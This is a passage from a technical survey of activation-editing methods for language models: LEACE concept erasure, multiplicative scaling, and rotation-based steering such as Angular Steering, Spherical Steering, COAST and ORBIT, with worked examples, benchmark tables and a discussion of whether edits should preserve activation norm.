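Here δ = (0, 2), so both edits change only the second coordinate. The ordinary projection sets it to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to rebuild the part of the second that is unrelated to the group, which halves the average squared change to 1.

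The order of the matrices in the formula matters. Singh and colleagues restate LEACE with Σ^(1/2) and its inverse swapped, which amounts to using w = Σδ. That version also makes the means equal, but its average squared change on these four points is 3.25, more than the ordinary projection's.

To erase part of speech from whole language models, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer. They fitted the edits in layer order, since each one changes the activations that later layers receive. Part of speech had 18 categories, so each edit removed several directions at once. The table shows the models' prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

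| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The models clearly rely on part of speech, but the orthogonal projection would have exaggerated how much. It also measured components from the origin rather than the mean, which may explain some of its extra damage.

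LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen activations, and in some models they grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection, just enough to stop the total variance from increasing. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices map the differences between group means to zero.

### What survives erasure

As the toy model showed, matching class means leaves non-linear information intact. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much remains after LEACE by training classifiers to recover the erased attribute. They used four vision models and 85 pairs of face-photograph attributes.

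| Classifier | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The method guarantees the first result, so it is not evidence that the erasure generalises. The second is slightly above chance because means estimated from a sample are never exact. The third matters most for steering, since later layers are non-linear too. But these experiments used image models, so they don't show whether a language model's own layers would recover an erased concept.

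Linear information can also survive within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men, and a score is 10 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. The women average 8 and the men 2. Adding 6 to every man's score makes the averages equal, but male surgeons now score 6 and female surgeons 0, so the score reveals gender within each profession. He and colleagues prove that some such difference must remain whenever the two attributes are associated and the edited activations still contain linear information about profession.

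This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues obtained with BERT representations of short biographies. Erasing gender reduced accuracy at predicting profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

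If the goal is to hide gender among people with the same profession, the edit should match means within each profession. He and colleagues tested such a version of LEACE on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Ordinary LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while the new version lowered it only to 0.865. Both left the tube about equally detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.767.

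Erasing a concept also differs from steering away from it. Singh and colleagues note that a model with toxicity erased might lose the ability to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and so produce more toxic text. Erasure suits cases where later layers should not use a concept. If the model should behave as though the concept were absent, setting the concept to its level in the harmless group is more suitable.

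### Multiplying the outputs of components

The edits so far need a specified direction. Another option is to scale a layer's output, which uses whatever direction the layer produces for the current input. If the layer adds o to the residual stream, multiplying its output by 1 + α adds a further αo.

In an early study of this approach, *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learned one multiplier for each chosen layer and token position, and compared the multipliers with learned vectors added in the same places. One task gave a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris", and then asked for the capital. The other asked who received a book in a sentence about two people. Training rewarded edits that could push the model towards either answer, left other predictions alone, and used few non-zero parameters.

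For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, editing one place in each of the 48 layers at every token takes 912 multipliers, while adding vectors at the same places takes 1,459,200 numbers. Across many training settings in GPT-2 Small, multipliers were about as good as vectors at balancing changed answers against side effects. But in one direct comparison on the capitals task, multipliers were clearly worse. The table shows how far, on average, the edits fell short of flipping the answer, where 0 means the edit always succeeded.

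| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Added vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Multipliers computed from each activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The third method learns a direction for each edited location and sets the multiplier according to how closely the activation aligns with that direction. This closes most of the gap and works on prompts of different lengths. Stoehr and colleagues tested only simple synthetic tasks on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so the study shows that scaling can be efficient but doesn't establish that it is generally as good as addition.

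Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested scaling on larger models and more realistic tasks. Their method, AUSteer, multiplies at most 100 individual coordinates inside the attention or feed-forward blocks. It works in three steps:

1. Record activations for up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers.
2. For each coordinate, count how often its value is higher for the good answer, and select the coordinates with the most consistent differences.
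3. Replace each selected coordinate x with x + γx. The size of γ grows with the consistency of the difference, and its sign is positive if good answers have higher values and negative otherwise.

The table shows average accuracy on three common-sense and two mathematics datasets.

| Model | No edit | Contrastive Activation Addition | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
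| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

These methods differ in where they act as well as how, so an ablation on Gemma is a fairer test of scaling than comparing them. In it, Feng and colleagues replaced the scaling with a fixed vector. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, to 82.1, still well above the unedited model. It fell by 4.9 points when they chose the coordinates at random, so the location of the edit mattered more on these tasks than whether it scaled or added. In a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, AUSteer raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points on the three common-sense datasets.

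Feng and colleagues say that scaling preserves a coordinate's sign, but this holds only when γ is greater than −1. Their best strength settings ranged from 8 to 100, so a negative γ would be about −4 or lower. At those values, the coordinate changes sign and grows at least threefold in magnitude, so the edit is closer to an amplified reflection.

AUSteer also has the zero-point problem. Suppose a coordinate averages −3 for good answers and −5 for bad ones. AUSteer sets γ positive because −3 is higher, but doubling a value of −4 gives −8, which is further from the good answers' average. Measuring each coordinate from a reference value would avoid this.

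### When scaling fails

Multiplication has little effect on a component near zero. Raising a component from 0.1 to 6 takes a factor of 60, and the same factor would raise another input's component from 2 to 120. Adding a constant as well, as affine concept editing does, solves this problem. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses a more flexible method in a network that controls robots, where a learned policy chooses both a multiplier and an offset for each selected feature at every time step.

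Scaling is also more sensitive than addition to errors in the direction, because it uses u both to measure the component and to change it. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along the true concept and 10 along an unrelated perpendicular direction, and our estimate of u is tilted 20° from the first towards the second. The measured component is then

1 × cos 20° + 10 × sin 20° ≈ 4.4.

With k = 3, the concept's component rises to about 9.2 instead of 3, and the unrelated component rises from 10 to about 13. With k = 0, the concept's component falls to about −3.1 instead of 0. The error is proportional to k − 1 and to the size of the unrelated component, so it differs between inputs. Adding a fixed vector tilted by 20° would also produce an error, but it would be the same for every input.

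## Rotating activations

Scaling changes an activation's component along one direction, while a rotation turns one direction toward another and so involves at least two directions. The simplest rotation acts in a single plane.

### Rotation in one plane

Choose two vectors b₁ and b₂ that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other (an orthonormal pair). Rotating h by an angle φ in their plane takes three steps:

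1. Measure the coordinates c₁ = b₁·h and c₂ = b₂·h. The part of h in the plane is p = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂, and the rest is q = h − p.
2. Turn the coordinates: c₁′ = c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ and c₂′ = c₁ sin φ + c₂ cos φ.
3. Add the rest back: h′ = q + c₁′b₁ + c₂′b₂.

For example, let b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 4, 2). The coordinates of h along b₁ and b₂ are 3 and 4, so p = (3, 2.4, 3.2) and q = (0, 1.6, −1.2). A 90° turn changes the coordinates to −4 and 3, which gives h′ = (−4, 3.4, 1.2). The squared length of the vector is 29 before and after the turn.

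The whole activation turns less than its part in the plane does. If s is the ratio of p's length to h's, the angle between h and h′ satisfies

cos(angle) = 1 − s²(1 − cos φ).

In the example, s is 0.93 and the activation turns by 82°. If s is only 0.1, even a half turn in the plane turns the activation by just 11.5°. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions typically has s ≈ 0.02, so a half turn in it turns the activation by about 2.5°. A plane rotation therefore has little effect unless a considerable part of the activation lies in the plane.

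This edit takes only two dot products per activation, whereas a general rotation has d(d − 1)/2 parameters and takes much more computation. Both rotate activations about the origin unless we first subtract their mean, as in the Procrustes fit.

### Turning by an angle and turning to an angle

Vu and Nguyen give two formulas for Angular Steering, their method of steering by rotation in a fixed plane. The first turns every activation by the same angle φ, as above. The second, which they use in practice, turns each activation to a chosen angle θ, measured from b₁:

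h′ = q + |p|(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ).

The table shows what each formula does to the coordinates in the plane.

| Before | Starting angle | Turned by 90° | Turned to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 53.1° | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| (4, −3) | −36.9° | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| (−6, 8) | 126.9° | (−8, −6) | (0, 10) |

Turning an activation to a fixed angle keeps the length of its part in the plane but discards that part's starting angle, so the first two activations become identical in the plane. It also isn't linear, unlike turning by a fixed angle. The first two activations add up to (7, 1), which goes to (0, 7.1), but their edited versions add up to (0, 10).

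If weekdays lie on a circle, turning by 103° moves each one two days ahead, while turning to 103° sends all seven to the same place. Turning to an angle is more useful if every answer should have the same tone, whatever the tone of the prompt. Turning by an angle has the advantage that it can be built into the model's weights. If the edit acts on the normalised input to a layer with matrix M, we can replace M with MW, where W is the rotation matrix, and run the model with no extra computation.

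Most published rotation methods turn activations to or towards a target. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) is an early example. More recent ones include *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) and COAST, from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). *ORBIT* extends the idea to several attributes at once.

| Method | Where the turn happens | How far each activation turns |
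|---|---|---|
| Selective Steering | A fixed plane | By the same angle |
| Angular Steering | A fixed plane | To a chosen angle |
| Householder Pseudo-Rotation | The plane of the activation and a learned direction | By an angle predicted for that activation |
| Spherical Steering | The plane of the activation and the target direction | Part of the way to the target |
| COAST | Any direction | To a chosen cosine with the target |
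| ORBIT | A subspace shared by several attributes | To a mixture of their directions |

Only the method in the first row applies the same linear map to every input. The other methods serve the same purpose as a steering vector, so their results are weak evidence about using rotation for cyclic steps.

### Whether both formulas keep the norm

*Selective Steering* claims that the target-angle formula changes an activation's norm and that only the fixed-angle formula preserves it. To prove this, it sets θ = 0, shows that h′ usually differs from h, and concludes that their lengths must differ too. That doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length. For example, rotating (3, 4) to 0° gives (5, 0), and both vectors have length 5.

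In fact, both formulas preserve the norm. The vector b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ has length 1 and is perpendicular to q, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

|h′|² = |q|² + |p|² = |h|².

In the three-dimensional example, turning h to 90° gives (0, 4.6, 2.8), whose squared length is still 29. The proof assumes that θ = 0 changes nothing, but in this formula θ = 0 turns everything to b₁.

In tests on refusal, the fixed-angle formula worked far better than the other at the same layers and the same θ. A likely reason is that θ is the angle to turn by in one formula and the angle to turn to in the other, and the experimenters had chosen its value to suit the fixed-angle version. The norm can't explain the difference in performance.

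*Selective Steering* edits only layers where the two groups' means have components of opposite sign along b₁. This choice is better justified, because a half turn about the origin has the same zero-point problem as a reflection, and selecting layers by sign avoids the worst cases.

### Choosing the plane

Vu and Nguyen build the plane for Angular Steering from differences of means:

1. Record activations after each normalisation step, at two places per layer, and compute the difference of means at each place.
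2. Take as b₁ the difference that is most similar, on average, to all the others, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Find the direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component), remove its part along b₁, and rescale the remainder to get b₂.

They use the same plane throughout the model, so θ is the only setting left to tune.

They tested the method on two pairs of emotions, happiness against sadness and anger against calm, using target angles 10° apart and having another model rate the answers. Happiness rose between 0° and 140° and fell between 290° and 310°. Anger was high up to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and stayed low until 180°. The happy range is centred closer to 215° than to the 180° expected if b₁ pointed exactly along sadness. Trying every angle can correct this kind of misalignment if the better direction lies in the plane.

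The plane can also contain unrelated features. Suppose b₁ stands for a cheerful tone and b₂ partly encodes the language of the text. Rotating an activation with coordinates (1, 4) to 0° gives (4.1, 0). This removes the language component and roughly quadruples the cheerful one, mostly because the language component was large. The method can't rule this out, because b₂ captures only how the estimates of b₁ differ between layers.

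This may be what happened in the smaller models that Vu and Nguyen tested. Two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, sometimes in the wrong language, while models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle. Adaptive Angular Steering, a variant that rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, reduced the problem. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all six ability benchmarks at angles between 160° and 280°. The variant is better for removing a feature than for introducing one, because it skips activations that point away from b₁.

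Alternatively, each activation h can have its own plane, the one that contains h and b₁. Vu and Nguyen compared the two choices by the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. The table gives the mean perplexity over all angles, with the highest in brackets.

| Model | No edit | Fixed plane | Plane through each activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
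| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |

The formula explains the spikes because a plane through h contains the whole activation, so q = 0, and turning to 0° replaces every activation with a multiple of b₁. The next layer then receives the same direction for every input. Turning to 90° only removes the concept and lengthens the rest to compensate, and benchmark accuracy was close to normal near that angle. However, a low mean can also result from repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

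Rotating an activation within a fixed plane leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, but it limits how strong the edit can be. After the rotation, the cosine between the activation and b₁ can't exceed s, the fraction of the activation's length that lies in the plane. Nguyen and colleagues criticise Angular Steering because this limit may prevent it from reaching a chosen concept score.

### Turning towards a direction

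In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen learn a boundary between desirable and undesirable activations and edit those on the undesirable side. They reflect an activation h across the boundary to get its mirror image h*, using the same formula as the swap of two concepts, with w now the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. This reflection may move the activation too far or not far enough, so a second trained component predicts an angle for each activation, and the edit rotates h by that angle in the plane of h and h*. For example, with w = (1, 0), the mirror image of (−3, 4) is (3, 4), which is 73.7° away. A predicted angle of 50° would give about (1.1, 4.9). Pham and Nguyen argue that learning such angles takes less computation than learning a rotation matrix for each activation. They report better results than steering vectors on several safety benchmarks, but their method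 needs training, which a difference of means does not.

You and colleagues avoid training by using the difference of means as the target direction u, rescaled to length 1. If θ is now the angle between h and u, their edit moves a fraction t of the way along the shortest arc:

h′ = |h| · [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ · h/|h| + sin(tθ) / sin θ · u].

This is spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, a standard tool in computer graphics. The plain-language summary of *Spherical Steering* (ICML 2026) compares it to turning a compass needle. As t increases from 0 to 1, the activation rotates from its original direction to the direction of u. The formula is undefined if h points exactly away from u, because there is then no single shortest arc between them.

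Adding a vector and then restoring the norm, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does, also turns h towards the vector in the same plane. But adding a fixed vector turns short activations further than long ones, while Slerp with a given t turns (3, 4) and (30, 40) by the same angle.

Slerp also shrinks everything perpendicular to u, because the component along u can grow only at the expense of the rest. For that reason, You and colleagues vary t with a gate, a rule that sets the strength for each token. The gate uses the cosine between h and u, and its score simplifies to

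δ = −tanh(κ cos θ),

where κ controls how sharply the score changes. It is close to 1 if h points away from u and close to −1 if it points towards u. The gate sets t = 0 when δ is at most a threshold β, and otherwise t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), capped between 0 and 1, where α is the strength.

For example, let κ = 10, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8. An activation with a cosine of −0.1 has δ = 0.76 and t = 0.53, so it turns by about 50°. Its cosine rises to 0.70, and its component perpendicular to u shrinks by 29%. An activation with a cosine of 0.1 stays unchanged, so a small difference in the starting cosine can determine whether an activation gets a very large edit or none.

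You et al. compared Spherical Steering with three other steering methods, including Contrastive Activation Addition. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, COPA asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, and StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly.

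| Benchmark | No edit | Best other steering method | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| COPA | 83.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 |
| StoryCloze | 74.7 | 79.0 | 89.1 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 80.1 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.6 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50.8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |

The gains over the best other method are 10 to 11 points on the first three benchmarks and at most about 1 point on the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 35.9% to 48.7%, compared with 43.3% with five worked examples in the prompt.

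Free-form answers to TruthfulQA improved less. In Llama, the share of answers that a judge model rated truthful hardly changed (82.3% to 82.1%), but the share rated informative rose from 58.6% to 66.6%. In Qwen, the truthful share rose from 83.7% to 88.0%, and the informative share hardly fell. With Contrastive Activation Addition, 99.0% of Qwen's answers were truthful, but the informative share fell from 88.9% to 68.6%.

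These comparisons combine two changes, since Spherical Steering uses both a rotation and a gate. You et al. also tested the rotation without the gate, and it still beat addition. They used a continuous version of rank to measure how much each edit reduced the variety of the activations. When both edits lowered this measure by about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate. But their main comparison didn't include a version of addition that restored the norm, so it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from preserving the norm or from adjusting the angle. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* argues against keeping the norm fixed as a general rule.

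Preserving the norm does not make a large rotation safe. The next table shows how the strength α affects the base version of Llama 3.1 8B when the edit is applied at one layer. The last column is the product of the two shares before it.

| α | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
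| 0.7 | 41.6 | 86.1 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

At full strength, the model is almost always truthful because it says almost nothing. Multiple-choice accuracy keeps rising as strength increases, so choosing the strength by that measure alone would lead to a nearly useless setting. In Qwen, the gate prevented most of this damage. With a threshold of 0.3, the quality of free-form answers stayed stable up to α = 1, while without a gate it fell sharply above α = 0.6.

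The number of edited layers also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, editing three layers instead of one raised the share of informative answers from 62.9% to 92.7% and multiple-choice accuracy from 45.4% to 47.1%, but both fell with four layers.

### Disturbing other features less

Slerp takes the shortest route to the target, which is the best one only if all other directions are equally costly to disturb. Nguyen and colleagues drop this assumption. If f is the direction of some other feature, replacing h with x changes the component along f by f·(x − h). The average squared change over all such features is

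(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where Σ here is the average of ffᵀ. COAST looks for the x that makes this as small as possible among all activations that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the target.

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so COAST estimates Σ by averaging hhᵀ over ordinary text. This estimate makes COAST penalize changes more heavily along directions in which activations are usually large. Unlike the covariance, this average includes the mean activation, so COAST also penalizes changes along the direction of the mean, even if activations barely vary along it.

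Suppose the target is (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the chosen cosine is 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which shrinks the last two coordinates by the same proportion. If changes to the second coordinate are penalized 25 times as heavily as changes to the others, the best result is about (0.6, 0.76, 0.26). It changes the second coordinate less and the third more, which lowers their combined penalty from 0.65 to 0.16. COAST finds such points by starting from Slerp's result and improving it step by step. If every direction perpendicular to the target is penalized equally, Slerp's result is already the best one.

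COAST and Slerp differed little in practice across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored within about 2 points of each other on the steering tests, which concerned refusal, and their average accuracy on six ability benchmarks differed by at most about 0.3 points. COAST was consistently better only on school mathematics, by 0.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-question test. It ran up to 4% slower than the unsteered model and less than 1.5% slower than Slerp.

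Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp did better to imperfect optimisation. Another possibility is that the quantity COAST minimises is only a rough guide to lost ability. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But the data points came from edits of different strengths, and stronger edits disturb more features and lower accuracy more. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the quantity predicts which of two equally strong edits will lower accuracy less.

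### Steering several attributes at once

Adding several steering vectors works badly if they have different lengths or conflicting directions. *ORBIT* found both problems in Llama 3.2 3B. At one layer, the longest personality-trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. At another layer, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding them cancelled part of each. Rotating in one plane per attribute doesn't solve this, because overlapping planes interfere and the result depends on the order of the rotations.

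ORBIT therefore makes one turn in a shared subspace:

1. Build a plane for each attribute, using its difference of means and the main direction in which its paired differences vary. Combine the planes into one subspace.
2. For each token, measure the component of h along each attribute's direction. If it is negative, its size becomes that attribute's weight, and otherwise the weight is zero.
3. Add up the attribute directions with these weights and rescale the sum to length 1 to get the target. If all the weights are zero, leave the token alone.
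4. Point the part of h inside the subspace at the target, keeping its length, and add the rest of h back.

Suppose two attributes lie along the first two axes, which span the subspace. For h = (−3, −4, 2), the weights are 3 and 4, the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the part of h in the subspace has length 5. The result is (3, 4, 2). Like turning to an angle, this edit discards the original direction within the subspace.

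The main tests used ToneBank, a set of prompts that a model can answer in an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise tone. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for every requested tone. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the balanced gain in brackets. The balanced gain is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in score. It is positive only if every requested tone improved.

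| Tones at once | No edit | Sum of steering vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 (+2.54) | 6.14 (+2.94) |
| 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 (+0.26) | 6.09 (+0.92) |
| 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 (−0.07) | 5.65 (+0.24) |

With three tones, the summed vectors had a slightly higher average, but ORBIT improved the tones more evenly. The same happened in Qwen2.5-7B. ORBIT's advantage was larger on a second benchmark, which tested personality traits such as humour and empathy. When steering two traits at once in Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 3.36, compared with 2.27 for the summed vectors and 1.69 without an edit. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering changed accuracy by less than 3 points on most general ability tests.

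The two methods also differ in how many layers they edit. ORBIT edits every layer at two points, while the summed vectors are applied at only a few layers because repeated additions build up and damage the text. *ORBIT* suggests that editing every layer explains the method's success with traits that are hard to steer by addition.

A rotation can only redirect the component an activation already has in the subspace, so it has little effect on tokens where that component is weak. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds a vector inside the subspace after the rotation and does not preserve the norm. In Qwen2.5-7B, rotation alone kept the text coherent but steered only weakly, and the best results came from combining it with a boost tuned for each set of attributes.

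## Whether an edit should keep the activation's length

Most rotation methods preserve an activation's length. Their designers argue that a concept lies in an activation's direction, and that later layers work best with activations of the usual length. In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen observed that activations within a layer tend to have roughly the same length. They argued that a large steering vector breaks this pattern and can make the output gibberish. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both ideas in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They found that concepts did lie almost entirely in direction, but that under strong steering, keeping the length fixed did more harm than letting it grow.

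### Separating length from angle

Let r be the norm of an activation h, u a vector of length 1 along the concept, and c the concept score. If e is the vector of length 1 along the part of h perpendicular to u, then

h = r(cu + √(1 − c²)e).

An edit can change the score c, the length r, or both. For example, let u = (1, 0) and h = (1.4, 4.8), so r = 5, c = 0.28 and e = (0, 1). Raising the score to 0.6 while keeping the length at 5 gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Adding a multiple of u leaves the second coordinate at 4.8, so to reach the same score we add 2.2u and get (3.6, 4.8), which points the same way as (3, 4) but has length 6.

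Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits. The settings in the table bring (1.4, 4.8) to a score of 0.6 with every edit. The last column applies the same settings to (−1.4, 4.8), which has the same length but points slightly away from the concept.

| Edit | (1.4, 4.8) goes to | (−1.4, 4.8) goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, h + 2.2u | (3.6, 4.8) | (0.8, 4.8) |
| Fixed shift, then restore the length | (3, 4) | (0.82, 4.93) |
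| Shift to a score of 0.6, with its own coefficient for each activation | (3.6, 4.8) | (3.6, 4.8) |
| Rotation to a score of 0.6 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Rotation by 20.6° towards u | (3, 4) | (0.38, 4.99) |
| Rotation to a score of 0.6, then multiply the length by 1.2 | (3.6, 4.8) | (3.6, 4.8) |

The two fixed shifts differ only in length. Shifting an activation to a target score γ also gives the same direction as rotating it to that score, but multiplies its length by √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²), where c is the starting score. When c is near zero, this factor is 1.05 for a target of 0.3, 1.15 for 0.5 and 1.40 for 0.7, so only a strong shift lengthens such activations noticeably.

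### What direction and length encode

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, which cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), film review sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and the toxicity of online comments (CivilComments). For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on the activations rescaled to norm 1, and one on the norm alone. The table gives the accuracy of some of these probes in per cent.

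| Model and dataset | Raw activation | Rescaled to length 1 | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 86.0 | 85.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SST-2 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CivilComments | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |

Across all 28 combinations, removing the length lowered probe accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. A linear probe on length alone can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made activations either unusually long or unusually short. Still, the result is strong evidence that these concepts are encoded in the activation's direction rather than its length.

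Length may still matter, because a model may use it for something other than storing concepts. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved activations in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, by equal distances, either by scaling each activation or by rotating it in a random direction. Activations in those layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 and scaling raised it by only 0.009. At a distance of 5, however, scaling cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. A probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 81.6% using direction alone and 29.7% using length alone, so its results gave little indication that grammar depended on length.

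This experiment randomly lengthened or shortened activations, which is probably more disruptive than lengthening them all by the same factor. The pattern reversed in TinyLlama, where small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses where Pythia uses LayerNorm. But both kinds of normalisation discard an activation's length, so this difference alone does not explain the reversal.

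### How much lengths vary

Like *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats the activations in a layer as points on a sphere. It reports that norms at the last token are tightly concentrated, and its method restores the original norm after each edit. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this concentration on ten collections of text, including news, code and scientific papers. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at the layer they later steered.

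| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8 | 149.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |

A sphere describes the activations of the last prompt token fairly well in Llama and Qwen, but it poorly describes those in Gemma or those across all the tokens of a prompt. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt often has a far larger norm than the rest. It acts as an attention sink, a token that many attention heads attend to by default. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread of norms to the extra normalisation it applies to the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks.

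A fixed shift turns short activations further than long ones, so its effect is uneven when lengths vary. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets the length of the added vector to a chosen fraction of each activation's norm. Activations that start with the same score then turn by the same angle, whatever their length, but they still get longer. At a fraction of 1, the top of the range tested, an activation with a score of 0 reaches 0.71 and becomes 41% longer.

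### Changing only the length

To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a target score and then multiplied their length by a factor β between 0.9 and 1.2. They edited one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, at every token. The table shows perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the score for the steered behaviour.

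| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1 | Behaviour, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, lengthening activations by a factor of 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This setting gave the lowest perplexity of the four lengths in all 70 runs at that target. The behaviour score differed by at most 2.5 points between the shortest and longest settings, so length mainly affected fluency.

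A model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still useless, and the behaviour score is lower at a target of 0.7 than at 0.3, where changing the length makes almost no difference. The factor of 1.8 therefore comes from a setting that nobody should choose. At the intermediate target of 0.5, which is more relevant in practice, lengthening the activation reduced perplexity by 22% on average, and from 19.2 to 11.2 times normal in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Perplexity was still falling at β = 1.2, the largest factor tested, so the best length for strong edits is unknown.

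Comparing shifts and rotations that move activations to the same score gives results consistent with this. The two edits performed similarly at low target scores, but at high ones the shift, which lengthens activations, had much lower perplexity and usually kept more MMLU accuracy.

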